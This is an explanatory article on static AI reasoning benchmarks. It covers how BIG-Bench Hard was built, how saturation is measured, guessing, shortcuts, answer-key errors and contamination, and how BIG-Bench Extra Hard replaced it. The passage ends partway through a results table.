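# Static reasoning benchmarks and AI agents: saturation, successor versions and the move from BIG-Bench Hard to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

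## What fixed reasoning tests measure, and what an agent does differently

A static reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with fixed answers that researchers use to test how well an AI model reasons. The questions may require logic, arithmetic, reading a table or interpreting an ambiguous sentence. The model gets each question once, and a fixed rule marks its answer right or wrong. Developers publish the percentage of correct answers when they release a model, and other people use these scores to compare models.

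One of the best-known examples is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues put together in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that model reports often use BBH as a stress test for reasoning. But much of what people now want from AI requires agents, which are systems that take actions, look at the results and carry on over many steps. Models normally do none of this when they are tested on BBH. Anyone who has a BBH score and must decide whether to rely on an agent needs to know how well the score predicts the agent's performance.

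### Questions, answer keys and accuracy

A benchmark is a set of items, each a question paired with the answer counted as correct. The list of these answers is the answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reprints a BBH item about three people playing a game. Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap balls, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Which ball does Bob have at the end? There are three options, and the answer in the key is yellow.

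Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. Interpreting it requires the chance baseline, which is the score that random guessing would get. The baseline is one in three for the ball item, but it varies widely across BBH, where some tasks offer two options and one, about the colors of objects on a surface, offers 18. An accuracy of 55% is barely above chance on a two-option task but far above it on the 18-option task.

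A benchmark also needs a rule for deciding when an answer matches the key. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) required the model's answer to match the key character for character. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models from which Kearns took his data, presented its BBH questions as multiple choice and counted the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model did not have to write one out.

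The text that a model receives is its prompt, which usually contains more than the question. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few worked examples before the question to show the kind of answer wanted. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also spell out the reasoning, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On the ball item, it would note who holds what after each swap. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, the documentation for a UK government-hosted version of the test, lists three settings: no examples, three examples with bare answers, and three examples with reasoning. Many recent models don't need such prompting because their developers have trained them to produce reasoning steps without it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call these models reasoning systems.

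Marking depends only on the final answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the reasoning in BBH's worked examples with nonsense that still ended in the right answer. One altered example simplified a logical expression because English supposedly does not permit multiple negatives. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, with sound examples, nonsensical ones and ones that gave no reasoning. Sound reasoning produced the highest average accuracy, but nonsense came close behind, and both beat answers alone. They also found that the original examples for at least three tasks contained logical errors that nobody had noticed. The experiment covered only one model, now an old one, and tested the effect of reasoning in the prompt rather than the reasoning the model wrote. Still, it is a good reason not to treat accuracy on a reasoning test as a direct measure of valid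 reasoning.

### From BIG-Bench to BIG-Bench Hard

BBH is a selection from the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-Bench), a much larger collection that appeared in 2022. According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks to it. The tasks ranged over biology, physics, common sense, logic puzzles and social bias. Human raters also worked on tasks, which gave a baseline.

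A collection of this size is unwieldy, and by 2022 models already did well on part of it. Suzgun and colleagues wanted the part where they did not. Schaeffer and colleagues give the fullest list of what the selection threw out:

- tasks with more than three subtasks
- tasks with fewer than 103 examples
- tasks for which there was no score from human raters
- tasks that used some other marking rule than multiple choice or exact match
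- tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater

Twenty-three tasks passed these filters. Only the last filter concerns difficulty; the others keep the test manageable and easy to mark. So BBH is not a representative sample of reasoning, or even of the reasoning in BIG-Bench. For example, it excludes any task that called for a free-form explanation, however hard. The tasks it includes were hard for the models of 2022, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, when testers asked them for an answer directly, but later models have caught up.

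Sources give the number of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard as either 23 or 27, and Inspect Evals gives both on the same page. The counts differ because two of the 23 tasks, logical deduction (putting objects in order from clues) and ball swapping, each come in versions with three, five and seven objects. The copy of the dataset used in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) lists each version as a separate task, and 21 plus six makes 27. The questions are the same either way. Suzgun and colleagues randomly drew at most 250 questions for each of the 27 subtasks. Of these subtasks, 24 have the full 250 and the other three have 187, 178 and 146, for a total of 6,511 questions. The two tasks with three versions account for 1,500 questions, nearly a quarter of the benchmark.

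The tasks are broadly either algorithmic or language tasks. The ball item is algorithmic because anyone who follows the procedure without a mistake gets the answer, and a short computer program could solve it. Other algorithmic tasks include evaluating a logical expression and sorting a list of words alphabetically.

In one item from the language group, the model reads "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off" and has to say whether the chief or the counselor took the day off, or whether it is impossible to tell. The keyed answer is the chief. That answer depends on a sense of what people normally tell each other rather than on a procedure, and a careful reader could argue for "impossible to tell". A single BBH percentage combines the language and algorithmic groups, even though they can respond differently to the same change in method. Schaeffer and colleagues found that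 Codex's high average with chain-of-thought prompting came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks, while gains on the language tasks were mediocre and some scores fell.

### An agent at work

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It "answers one prompt and stops", as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it, and keeps no memory between calls. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it take actions, see their results and continue over many steps. That software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the prompts, the memory and the loop that calls the model again after each action.

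Some people say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face separates the two words, using "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for interpreting scores, since anything around the model may affect how well the agent does. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. They cite SWE-agent, a coding agent tested on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Its designers substantially improved its results by redesigning the interface between model and computer while keeping the same model.

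Anthropic describes a small task that shows the loop. An agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty, using tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The agent might start by opening the login code, which the scaffold puts into the model's next prompt. The model finds the faulty check, adds a line that rejects an empty password and runs the tests. The test for an empty password passes, but the test for a password that is missing altogether fails. The error message comes back as text, and the model works out from it that the new line covers only one of the two cases. It rewrites the line and runs the tests again. Both pass, and the agent stops.

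The log of such a run is called a trajectory. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) defines each step of a trajectory as an action, such as a file edit, and the observation that came back. The scoring also differs from BBH's. Many different edits would work, so the tests check the state in which the agent left the code instead of comparing an answer with a key. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight but succeeds only if the reservation is in the database.

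### What the single question leaves out

Guo and colleagues describe traditional benchmarks as static, short-horizon and self-contained, meaning that the input is fixed, the tester marks the output once, and nothing in the environment changes in response to what the model does. Even the small login repair involves three things that these benchmarks leave out.

One difference is that an agent can adapt to feedback. The agent's first repair was wrong, but the run succeeded because the model used the error message to correct it. A BBH item gives the model no chance to correct a wrong first answer. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore differ a lot in how well they recover from errors, and you can't tell from their accuracy which one recovers better.

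An agent also has to keep a long task on course. The login repair took half a dozen actions, but a bigger job may take hundreds. The agent has to keep track of the goal and what it has already tried, and an early mistake can spoil a lot of later work. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one, its chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. So a four-point difference on single steps, which looks minor in a table of benchmark results, could become a very large one on a longer job. This is only a rough illustration, because agents do repair errors, as in the login case, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. A test of single questions provides no way to estimate how these two factors would change the result.

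The last thing fixed tests omit is learning from earlier tasks. A programmer who had fixed one login fault would probably be quicker to fix a similar one in the same code a week later. This is called continual learning, which means using experience of earlier tasks to get better at later ones without losing the earlier skills. When a tester gives a model each question separately, the model has no earlier experience to draw on. Most agent benchmarks share this gap. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) criticizes them for treating tasks as isolated, one-shot challenges, and *AhaBench* (2026) argues that measuring continual learning properly requires keeping the later test fixed while varying the experience before it.

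### From a score to a conclusion

A score on a fixed test measures only how often a model's answers matched the answer key on those questions, with a particular prompt and marking rule. Drawing a conclusion about an agent from that score takes two further inferences, and either can be wrong.

The first inference is from the score to an ability of the model. Kearns complains that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the two were the same, although a model may have seen the questions during training and rewording them can change its results drastically. The second inference is from the model's ability to the agent's performance, which also depends on the scaffold and the length of the work. A model that tracks seven balls through their swaps without error may still lose track of what it is doing in a day-long job. Conversely, a model that tracks the balls badly may do well as an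 agent if the scaffold lets it write and run a ten-line program that tracks them.

The score is still useful, but only as indirect evidence. An agent's model has to understand an instruction and draw a correct inference at nearly every step, so a model that does this badly on short questions is probably a poor choice for long tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" and warn that existing methods do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real-world settings. The people who ran the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which used BBH as one of its six benchmarks, stopped taking submissions in March 2025. According to Kearns, they considered it obsolete because models were improving in reasoning and agentic work, neither of which the six benchmarks assessed.

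The first step in interpreting a score is to check whether the benchmark still separates the best models. If it doesn't, the next step is to build or choose a harder successor, such as BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) for BBH. One then has to examine the details behind the reported number, link scores from different versions, and choose which version to report. After that, one has to measure long tasks and learning directly, because the fixed questions don't test them.

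## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the best models, and why scores are high

A benchmark can still rank the best models after their scores pass 90% or so, the point at which people often call it saturated. For example, it clearly ranks the top five models if they score 91%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99%, but it can't rank them at all if they all score 60%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top scores are so close that the differences could be noise and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The five best models on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so it is saturated. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly update the questions, the top five were about a point apart at roughly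 79%, which the paper suggests is stagnation.

Saturation and stagnation require different responses. A saturated benchmark leaves almost no room for even a much better model to score higher. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example in conference slides with the same title as the paper. Faults in a benchmark can also cause stagnation, as in the ties among leading coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject working fixes.

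This definition does not depend on human performance. BBH consists of tasks on which models had scored below the average human rater, but models that all beat this rater can still get different scores.

### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use a number between 0 and 1 to measure how close the top scores on a leaderboard are. They start with the five best scores, written as fractions, and compare the highest, s₁, with the fifth, s₅.

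1. Estimate the noise in each score with the standard error, which is roughly how far the score would move if the tester drew a different set of similar questions. The formula is SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff). Here n_eff is the "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set to n^0.5, the square root of the real number.
2. Combine the two standard errors into one for the gap: SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
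3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap between their scores equals one standard error and to 0.02 when it equals two.

Suppose the best model on BBH scores 93% and the fifth-best scores 87%. BBH has 6,511 questions, so n_eff is about 81. The standard errors are 0.028 and 0.037, which combine to 0.047. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by the combined standard error gives an R of 1.28 and an index of about 0.20. If the fifth-best model scores 91% instead, the combined standard error is 0.043, R is 0.47 and the index is about 0.80.

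Akhtar and colleagues divide the index into five levels. The last column of this table gives the gap that would put BBH at each level, by their formula, if the best model scored 93%.

| Index | Saturation level | Gap between first and fifth model on BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | very high | under 1.4 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | high | 1.4 to 2.6 points |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | moderate | 2.6 to 5 points |
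| 0.01 to 0.3 | low | 5 to 11 points |
| under 0.01 | very low | over 11 points |

So with a fifth score of 87% the saturation of BBH is low, and with 91% it is high.

The index does not depend on the second, third and fourth scores. If the top five were 93%, 92.9%, 92.9%, 92.8% and 87%, the index would still be 0.20, although the benchmark could not separate the best four models. Calculated from only the top three scores, it would be almost exactly 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose five because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for about five to seven recent, capable models. They worried that using fewer scores would give unstable results and using more would bring in outdated models.

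The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench gets a higher index than Math-500 (0.99 versus 0.92), although LiveBench had about 20 points left to gain. A high index therefore shows only that the top models are tied, and someone still has to judge how much higher scores could go.

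### What the square root changes

The usual standard error formula uses the full number of questions under the square root. With all 6,511 questions, the gap between 93% and 91% is 4.2 standard errors instead of 0.47. The index then drops from 0.80 to about 0.00000002, which would change BBH's rating from high saturation to very low.

Akhtar and colleagues say they use the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the standard errors of the largest benchmarks would be so small that even trivial gaps would count as clear separation. The square root makes benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare, but the resulting standard error does not estimate how noisy the scores are. For BBH, it is nine times as large as the standard error from the usual formula.

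Some increase is reasonable, because the usual formula accounts only for chance in which questions ended up in the test, while leaderboards often mix scores from different prompts and marking rules. If two companies each tested in their own way, a two-point gap between their scores may not reflect a real difference between their models. But there is no reason to think this extra noise depends on the number of questions in the way the square root implies.

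Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with other settings to see how much the choice matters. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed at the same level when the index used the full number of questions, 23.3% when it ignored the number of questions, and 48.3% when it used the top three models instead of the top five. They report that most benchmarks that changed level moved to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the original and the changed settings. It is therefore fairly safe to use the index to say that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but a label such as "low" depends heavily on the chosen settings.

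The paper also contains a yes-or-no rule that can conflict with the saturation levels. The rule counts the top models as statistically alike if the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors. With the square root in place, the first and fifth models on BBH would count as alike even if they were almost ten points apart. Scores of 93% and 87% would therefore indicate low saturation on the index, even though the difference between them would not be reliable under the rule.

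A comparison of two models on BBH under identical conditions should use the full number of questions. When scores are around 92%, a gap of more than about one point is then unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a general difference in reasoning. A two-point gap is 130 questions, about half of a 250-question task, so a model could fall that far behind by misunderstanding the answer format on one task.

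### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules, had usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the final 60.

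Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so the 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had a low index of 0.22 because its top five scores spanned 11.4 points. These values describe the leaderboards at the time of collection, and a few new models can change them.

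The researchers expected private test questions to delay saturation because developers could not train on them. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks and the eight private ones. They think that when developers optimise against the same kind of test for years, scores converge even if no questions leak. That is plausible, but a comparison with only eight private benchmarks could easily miss a moderate benefit. Private tests may also be useful because they make it harder for a model to score well by remembering answers.

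Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This increase with age was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that considered many properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Once the analysis accounted for age, neither how often researchers cited a benchmark nor whether its answers were multiple-choice or free-form had a clear effect.

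Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests. But part of this result comes from how the index is calculated. A test with 100 times as many questions has a standard error about a third as large, so the same gap between models produces a lower index. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but the regression can't show that models stay further apart on them.

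Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about this finding because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the expert ones may differ in other ways.

The main counts are the same in the February 2026 preprint and the later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The most important change is to the definition of a saturated benchmark, for which Akhtar and colleagues required in the preprint that "future improvements are not possible". The conference version requires only that further improvements are too small to distinguish statistically. It also adds a sixth hypothesis, about questions written from templates, the tests with other settings, and the case studies of benchmarks such as Math-500.

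### Two verdicts on BBH

Both versions of the paper name BBH as an expert-curated benchmark that remains unsaturated. But a year earlier, in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) had called BBH saturated and built BBEH to replace it. They pointed out that the latest models scored over 90% on BBH overall and almost perfectly on many of its tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of saturation. Kazemi and colleagues look mainly at how high the scores are, while the index depends on the gaps between them. If the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 87%, BBH is saturated by the first definition but has low saturation on the index. The preprint's requirement that no improvement be possible is even harder to meet, because a model that scores 93% still gets about 456 questions wrong.

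The leaderboard data probably explain another part. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards are out of date and leave out new models. This is especially likely to affect BBH because, according to Kazemi and colleagues, developers had already stopped including it in their latest reports. When developers consider a benchmark solved, they stop publishing scores on it, and the leaderboard keeps the older, more varied scores. One weaker model in fifth place is then enough to make the benchmark look unsaturated. Different prompts and marking rules can also spread out the scores of equally capable models.

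Kazemi and colleagues' verdict is probably the better guide for choosing among today's best models, because BBH left little room for higher scores even when they wrote, and models have improved a great deal since. One could check this by running five current models on BBH with the same prompt and marking rule and comparing their scores on each task. BBH may still distinguish between weaker models, such as small ones that run on a phone.

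### Guessing, shortcuts and short questions

High scores on BBH could mean that models have mastered the kinds of reasoning it was meant to test, or that the test is easier than it looks. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability is settled. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the saturation of BBH to rapid progress and flaws in its design.

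One flaw is that models can score points by guessing. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five. The Kearns thesis lists the two-option tasks, which include judging whether a logical argument is valid and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Random guessing gets about 50% on each of these eight tasks and at least 20% on each of the other five. It would therefore average nearly 22% across all 23 tasks even if it got nothing on the remaining ten.

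Guessing explains little of a score above 90%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its expected score is k + (1 − k)c. A score of 90% on a two-option task therefore corresponds to knowing 80% of the answers. Guessing has a more serious effect on comparisons between models, because it shrinks the gaps between their scores. On the same task, a model that knows 80% of the answers and one that knows 90% have expected scores of 90% and 95%, so guessing halves the gap from 10 points to 5.

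Some questions also have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model has to name the shape that a line of code draws. An M moves the pen to a point and an L draws a straight line. Kazemi and colleagues noticed that whenever the code contains three L commands, the answer is "triangle", so a model can learn to count the L's without working out where the lines go. Accuracy on the original items can't reveal this shortcut, because counting and geometric reasoning give the same answer. One could test for it by writing new items in which three lines don't form a triangle and checking whether accuracy drops.

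The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters (roughly a paragraph), and Kazemi and colleagues say that a typical problem takes only a few steps of reasoning. Having so few steps hides differences in reliability, which compound over many steps. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier calculation for agents, models that get 98% and 99.5% of steps right would score about 92% and 98% on four-step questions, but about 67% and 90% on 20-step questions. For BBEH, Kazemi and colleagues wrote longer problems with more steps and tried to remove the shortcuts.

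### What a BBH average measures

Even without these flaws, it would be unclear which ability a high average reflects. One reason is that in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, illogical worked examples helped Codex almost as much as logical ones. Two earlier experiments by other researchers had suggested the same, but critics objected that they covered only a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues chose BBH.

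One of the researchers' illogical examples is "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." They wrote each illogical example once and didn't try to improve it, so better-chosen ones might have worked even better. They first had to correct some of the logically sound examples. In one of the original arithmetic examples, −41 changes to −61 partway through, but the answer is still 123, the correct product of −41 and −3. BBH's creators confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections.

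The results varied widely across tasks, and no prompt style was best on all of them. A natural explanation is that worked examples mainly show the answer format and get the model to write out steps. If so, the finding matters less for the high scores of current reasoning systems, which don't need such examples.

Kearns used statistics to examine construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. He took the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 of the 23 tasks, since the leaderboard did not report the other four for every model. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 between pairs of tasks. The correlation was as high as 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying.

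Kearns then fitted a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities. The equation is B = LF + E, where B contains every model's score on every task, F contains each model's level on the hidden factors, L gives how much each task depends on each factor, and E is what the factors don't explain. When he used five factors, one of them accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models. Kearns concluded that the factor is a proxy for size and not a general ability.

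That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Model size explains less than half of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the individual task scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Good training data could also make a model better at everything, whatever its size.

Kearns preferred a different model, in which size influences the hidden abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off near chance and near 100%. Instead of one dominant factor, this model produced three substantial ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One is associated with simple counting and parsing, one with tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and one with keeping track of things over several steps. The last appears mostly in the largest models. But almost the same three factors appeared when he kept the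 S-shaped curve and left size out, so the curve is more likely than size to explain the split. His model also predicted scores on an unseen task somewhat better than an older method (average squared error of 1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The thesis still gives a good reason not to treat a BBH average as a measure of 23 separate skills. The tasks overlap heavily, and much of that overlap is a general difference between stronger and weaker models. Someone choosing a model for an agent may learn more from the tasks that require tracking a changing situation, such as ball swapping, than from the average. These results come from open models, most of them far from today's best, so they don't show what separates the top five.

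### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of a benchmark's questions, a model that reasons perfectly will score only about 95%. A score of 93% on that benchmark may therefore leave almost no useful room for improvement.

Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models, because those models make few mistakes of their own. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares 103 models on 10,980 images from ImageNet-Hard, a test in which models identify what is in a picture. For each of the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of its supposed errors were on images whose labels reviewers had flagged as wrong. A small share of wrong answers in BBH's key would produce a similar result. If 3% were wrong, that would be 195 questions, equal to about 43% of the answers marked wrong for a model that scores 93%.

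Text benchmarks have the same problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found pervasive label errors. Leading models still failed some simple problems after the errors were cleaned up, including elementary-school word problems. The errors had hidden these failures because a model's last few mistakes are easy to dismiss as faults in the test when a benchmark contains bad questions.

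Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the reasoning of BBH's worked examples, not in its answer key. Experts could check the key with the method from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which is to review the items where models disagree with the official label. In one of that paper's items, the source text calls Hillary Clinton the 2016 Democratic nominee for president, and the model has to say whether the text supports the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." The official label was no, the models answered yes, and the experts agreed with the models.

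The best place to start on BBH would be the questions to which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Many of these would probably be language questions with a debatable answer, such as the one about the chief and the counselor. For the algorithmic tasks, a short program can check every answer key. Experts should also recheck a sample of the questions that models get "right", because checking only disagreements will miss questions where the models' answer matches a wrong key.

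### Questions in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data included the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. BBH has been public since 2022, so its questions could easily have ended up in the web text that developers train on. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million samples from various benchmarks. Exposure makes a high score harder to interpret, even though the model may not have memorized the answers.

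One way to check whether a model has already seen a test question is to hide part of the question and ask the model to fill it in. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude did this with suspiciously high accuracy on real test questions. The test works best when the hidden part is arbitrary, such as the colours of the balls in a BBH item, because a model that has never seen the item can only guess.

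A more direct test is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. This is easy for ball swapping, where a program can produce any number of items with new names, objects and swaps, and calculate the right answers. If a model scores 98% on the originals and 97% on new items of equal difficulty, contamination explains almost none of its original score. If it scores only 80% on the new items, it has probably memorised many of the originals, or at least adapted to details of their wording. The language tasks are harder to check this way, because people have to write the new items and make sure they are no harder than the old ones.

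If a model keeps giving the official answer to questions where that answer is clearly wrong, it has probably seen the answer key. A model that reasons well should give a different answer, unless the question invites the same mistake from everyone.

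## How BIG-Bench Extra Hard was built and what it found

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) covers the same 23 areas of reasoning as BBH, with a harder task in each. Kazemi and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, released it in February 2025, when leading models scored over 90% on BBH. On BBEH's headline score, the best general-purpose model got 9.8% and the best reasoning model got 44.8%.

The team revised each task until two particular models did badly on it, which made the test hard but may also have affected which models do well on it.

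### Revising tasks until two models did badly

The quickest way to get a harder test would have been to keep only the BBH questions that models still got wrong. But few such questions were left, and many of those probably have debatable or wrong answers in the key. The result would also lose most of BBH's variety, which is why people used it to test general reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues replaced the tasks one for one instead:

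1. They took a BBH task and identified the kind of reasoning it tests.
2. They wrote a new task, or adapted one from an earlier dataset, that needs a similar kind of reasoning but is much harder. Many of the new tasks also need a further skill.
3. They tried the task on two reference models. One was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and the other was a Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers.
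4. If either model scored 70% or more, they made the task harder and tried again. They stopped when both were below 70%.

Using a thinking model as well avoids a problem with BBH, where scores on many tasks rose as soon as testers let models write out their steps. A task that is still hard for a model that reasons at length is less likely to become easy in this way.

The 70% rule only limits how easy a task can be for these two models, so the tasks still vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the original results, scored 90% on counting objects and 16% on choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon. It already scored above 70% on five of the 23 tasks when BBEH came out.

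### How the Boolean expressions task changed

In the BBH task called Boolean Expressions, the model works out whether a short logical expression, such as "not True or (False and True)", is true or false. Kazemi and colleagues first tried making the expressions longer, since every extra operation is another chance to make a mistake. This didn't work because the expressions were already valid Python code. The model evaluated them with Python, so their length hardly mattered.

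BIG-Bench Extra Hard then replaced some of the Trues and Falses with statements. Some are factual claims, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and others are small calculations, such as whether 24 − 2 is greater than 48 / 2. Each statement is easy on its own, but Python can't evaluate the factual claims. The model has to judge every statement itself and keep track of the results inside a long expression.

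The final version also has five expressions in each question, similar in length and appearance, and asks which one is true. Random guessing therefore scores 20% instead of 50%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 22.5% on this version, hardly better than guessing, while o3-mini scored 67%.

A model's score on this task may understate how well an agent built on it would do, because a scaffold with a code tool could make up for the model's weakness, as with ball swapping. The most reliable way to solve the first version was to run the expression as code, as a good agent with a Python tool should. Kazemi and colleagues had a good reason to block this shortcut, since they wanted to test reasoning and not the ability to call a program. But such an agent could probably handle the final version too, by judging the statements one at a time, replacing each with True or False and running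 the result. A code tool could probably also make up for a model's weakness in sorting words, counting objects and multi-step arithmetic.

Mixing in facts also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. A model that mistakenly treats Toronto as the capital of Canada can reason correctly and still get the question wrong. The facts are easy enough that this should rarely affect strong models, but it could lower the scores of small ones.

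### Five tasks before and after

The other tasks changed in different ways. This table compares five BBH tasks with their replacements.

| BBH task | BBEH replacement | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects: follow three to seven objects through a few swaps | Shuffled objects: follow the objects through a much longer text | Keeping track over a long input |
| Hyperbaton: choose the sentence with normal English adjective order | Hyperbaton: work out an invented adjective order from examples and apply it | Learning a rule that conflicts with habit |
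| Dyck languages: close a series of open brackets | Dyck languages: find the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket problem | Checking someone else's reasoning |
| Penguins in a table: answer a question about a small table | Buggy tables: repair a faulty table from a description of the fault, then calculate an answer | Reconstructing data before using it |
| Snarks: choose the sarcastic sentence from two | SARC triples: decide whether each of three online comments is sarcastic | Getting three judgements right together |

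The new version of hyperbaton makes the task harder without just making it longer. English speakers say "big red car" rather than "red big car", and this adjective order is common in a model's training data. In the BBEH task, the examples follow a different order, which the model has to apply instead of the usual one. This is a small test of learning from new information, although everything the model needs is in one prompt and the tester gives no feedback.

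Random guessing would score about 50% on the old sarcasm task. SARC triples lowers that to an expected 12.5% (0.5³) by requiring three correct yes-or-no answers. Scoring the three together also makes a model's score lower than its accuracy on individual comments. GPT-4o's 38.5% is what a model would score if it judged each comment correctly about 73% of the time and its errors were independent.

Some replacements are only loosely related to the original tasks. One BBH task asks what kind of error a German-to-English translation contains. Its replacement, Linguini, has linguistics olympiad puzzles that require working out the rules of a little-known language from a few examples. Both are about language, but a model could be good at one and bad at the other. A much lower score on a replacement task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed at a harder form of the same skill.

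### Size and origin of the questions

BBEH has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each of 22 tasks and 120 for the remaining one, Disambiguation QA. A smaller version, BBEH Mini, has 460 questions, 20 chosen at random from each task. The full benchmark has fewer questions than BBH, but Kazemi and colleagues found that its inputs were about six times as long and that a model's outputs were about seven times as long. They used output length as a rough measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

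About ten of the tasks draw on datasets that predate BBEH's release in 2025, according to the credits on the project's GitHub page. The Web of Lies task, about who is telling the truth, draws on LiveBench, and the caption task uses data from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. Members of the BBEH team created several of the other datasets, including BoardgameQA, which tests reasoning from contradictory rules. Models may therefore have seen some of these questions, or very similar ones, before BBEH came out. The whole benchmark has since been public for almost two years, so contamination could explain a high score from a recent model, as it could on BBH.

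### The results from 2025

The general-purpose model that scored 9.8% was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning model that scored 44.8% was o3-mini on its "high" setting, which allows the most reasoning. The conference version of the paper, from July 2025, gives 23.9% and 54.2% for the same two categories because Kazemi and colleagues used a different average in the abstract. These results are for old models and don't indicate what the best current models can do.

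The differences between tasks are more informative than the totals. The table compares o3-mini (high) with GPT-4o on 12 of the 23 tasks, using the original scores.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 6.5% | 90.0% | +83.5 |
| Temporal sequence (finding a time that fits several schedules) | 0.0% | 68.5% | +68.5 |
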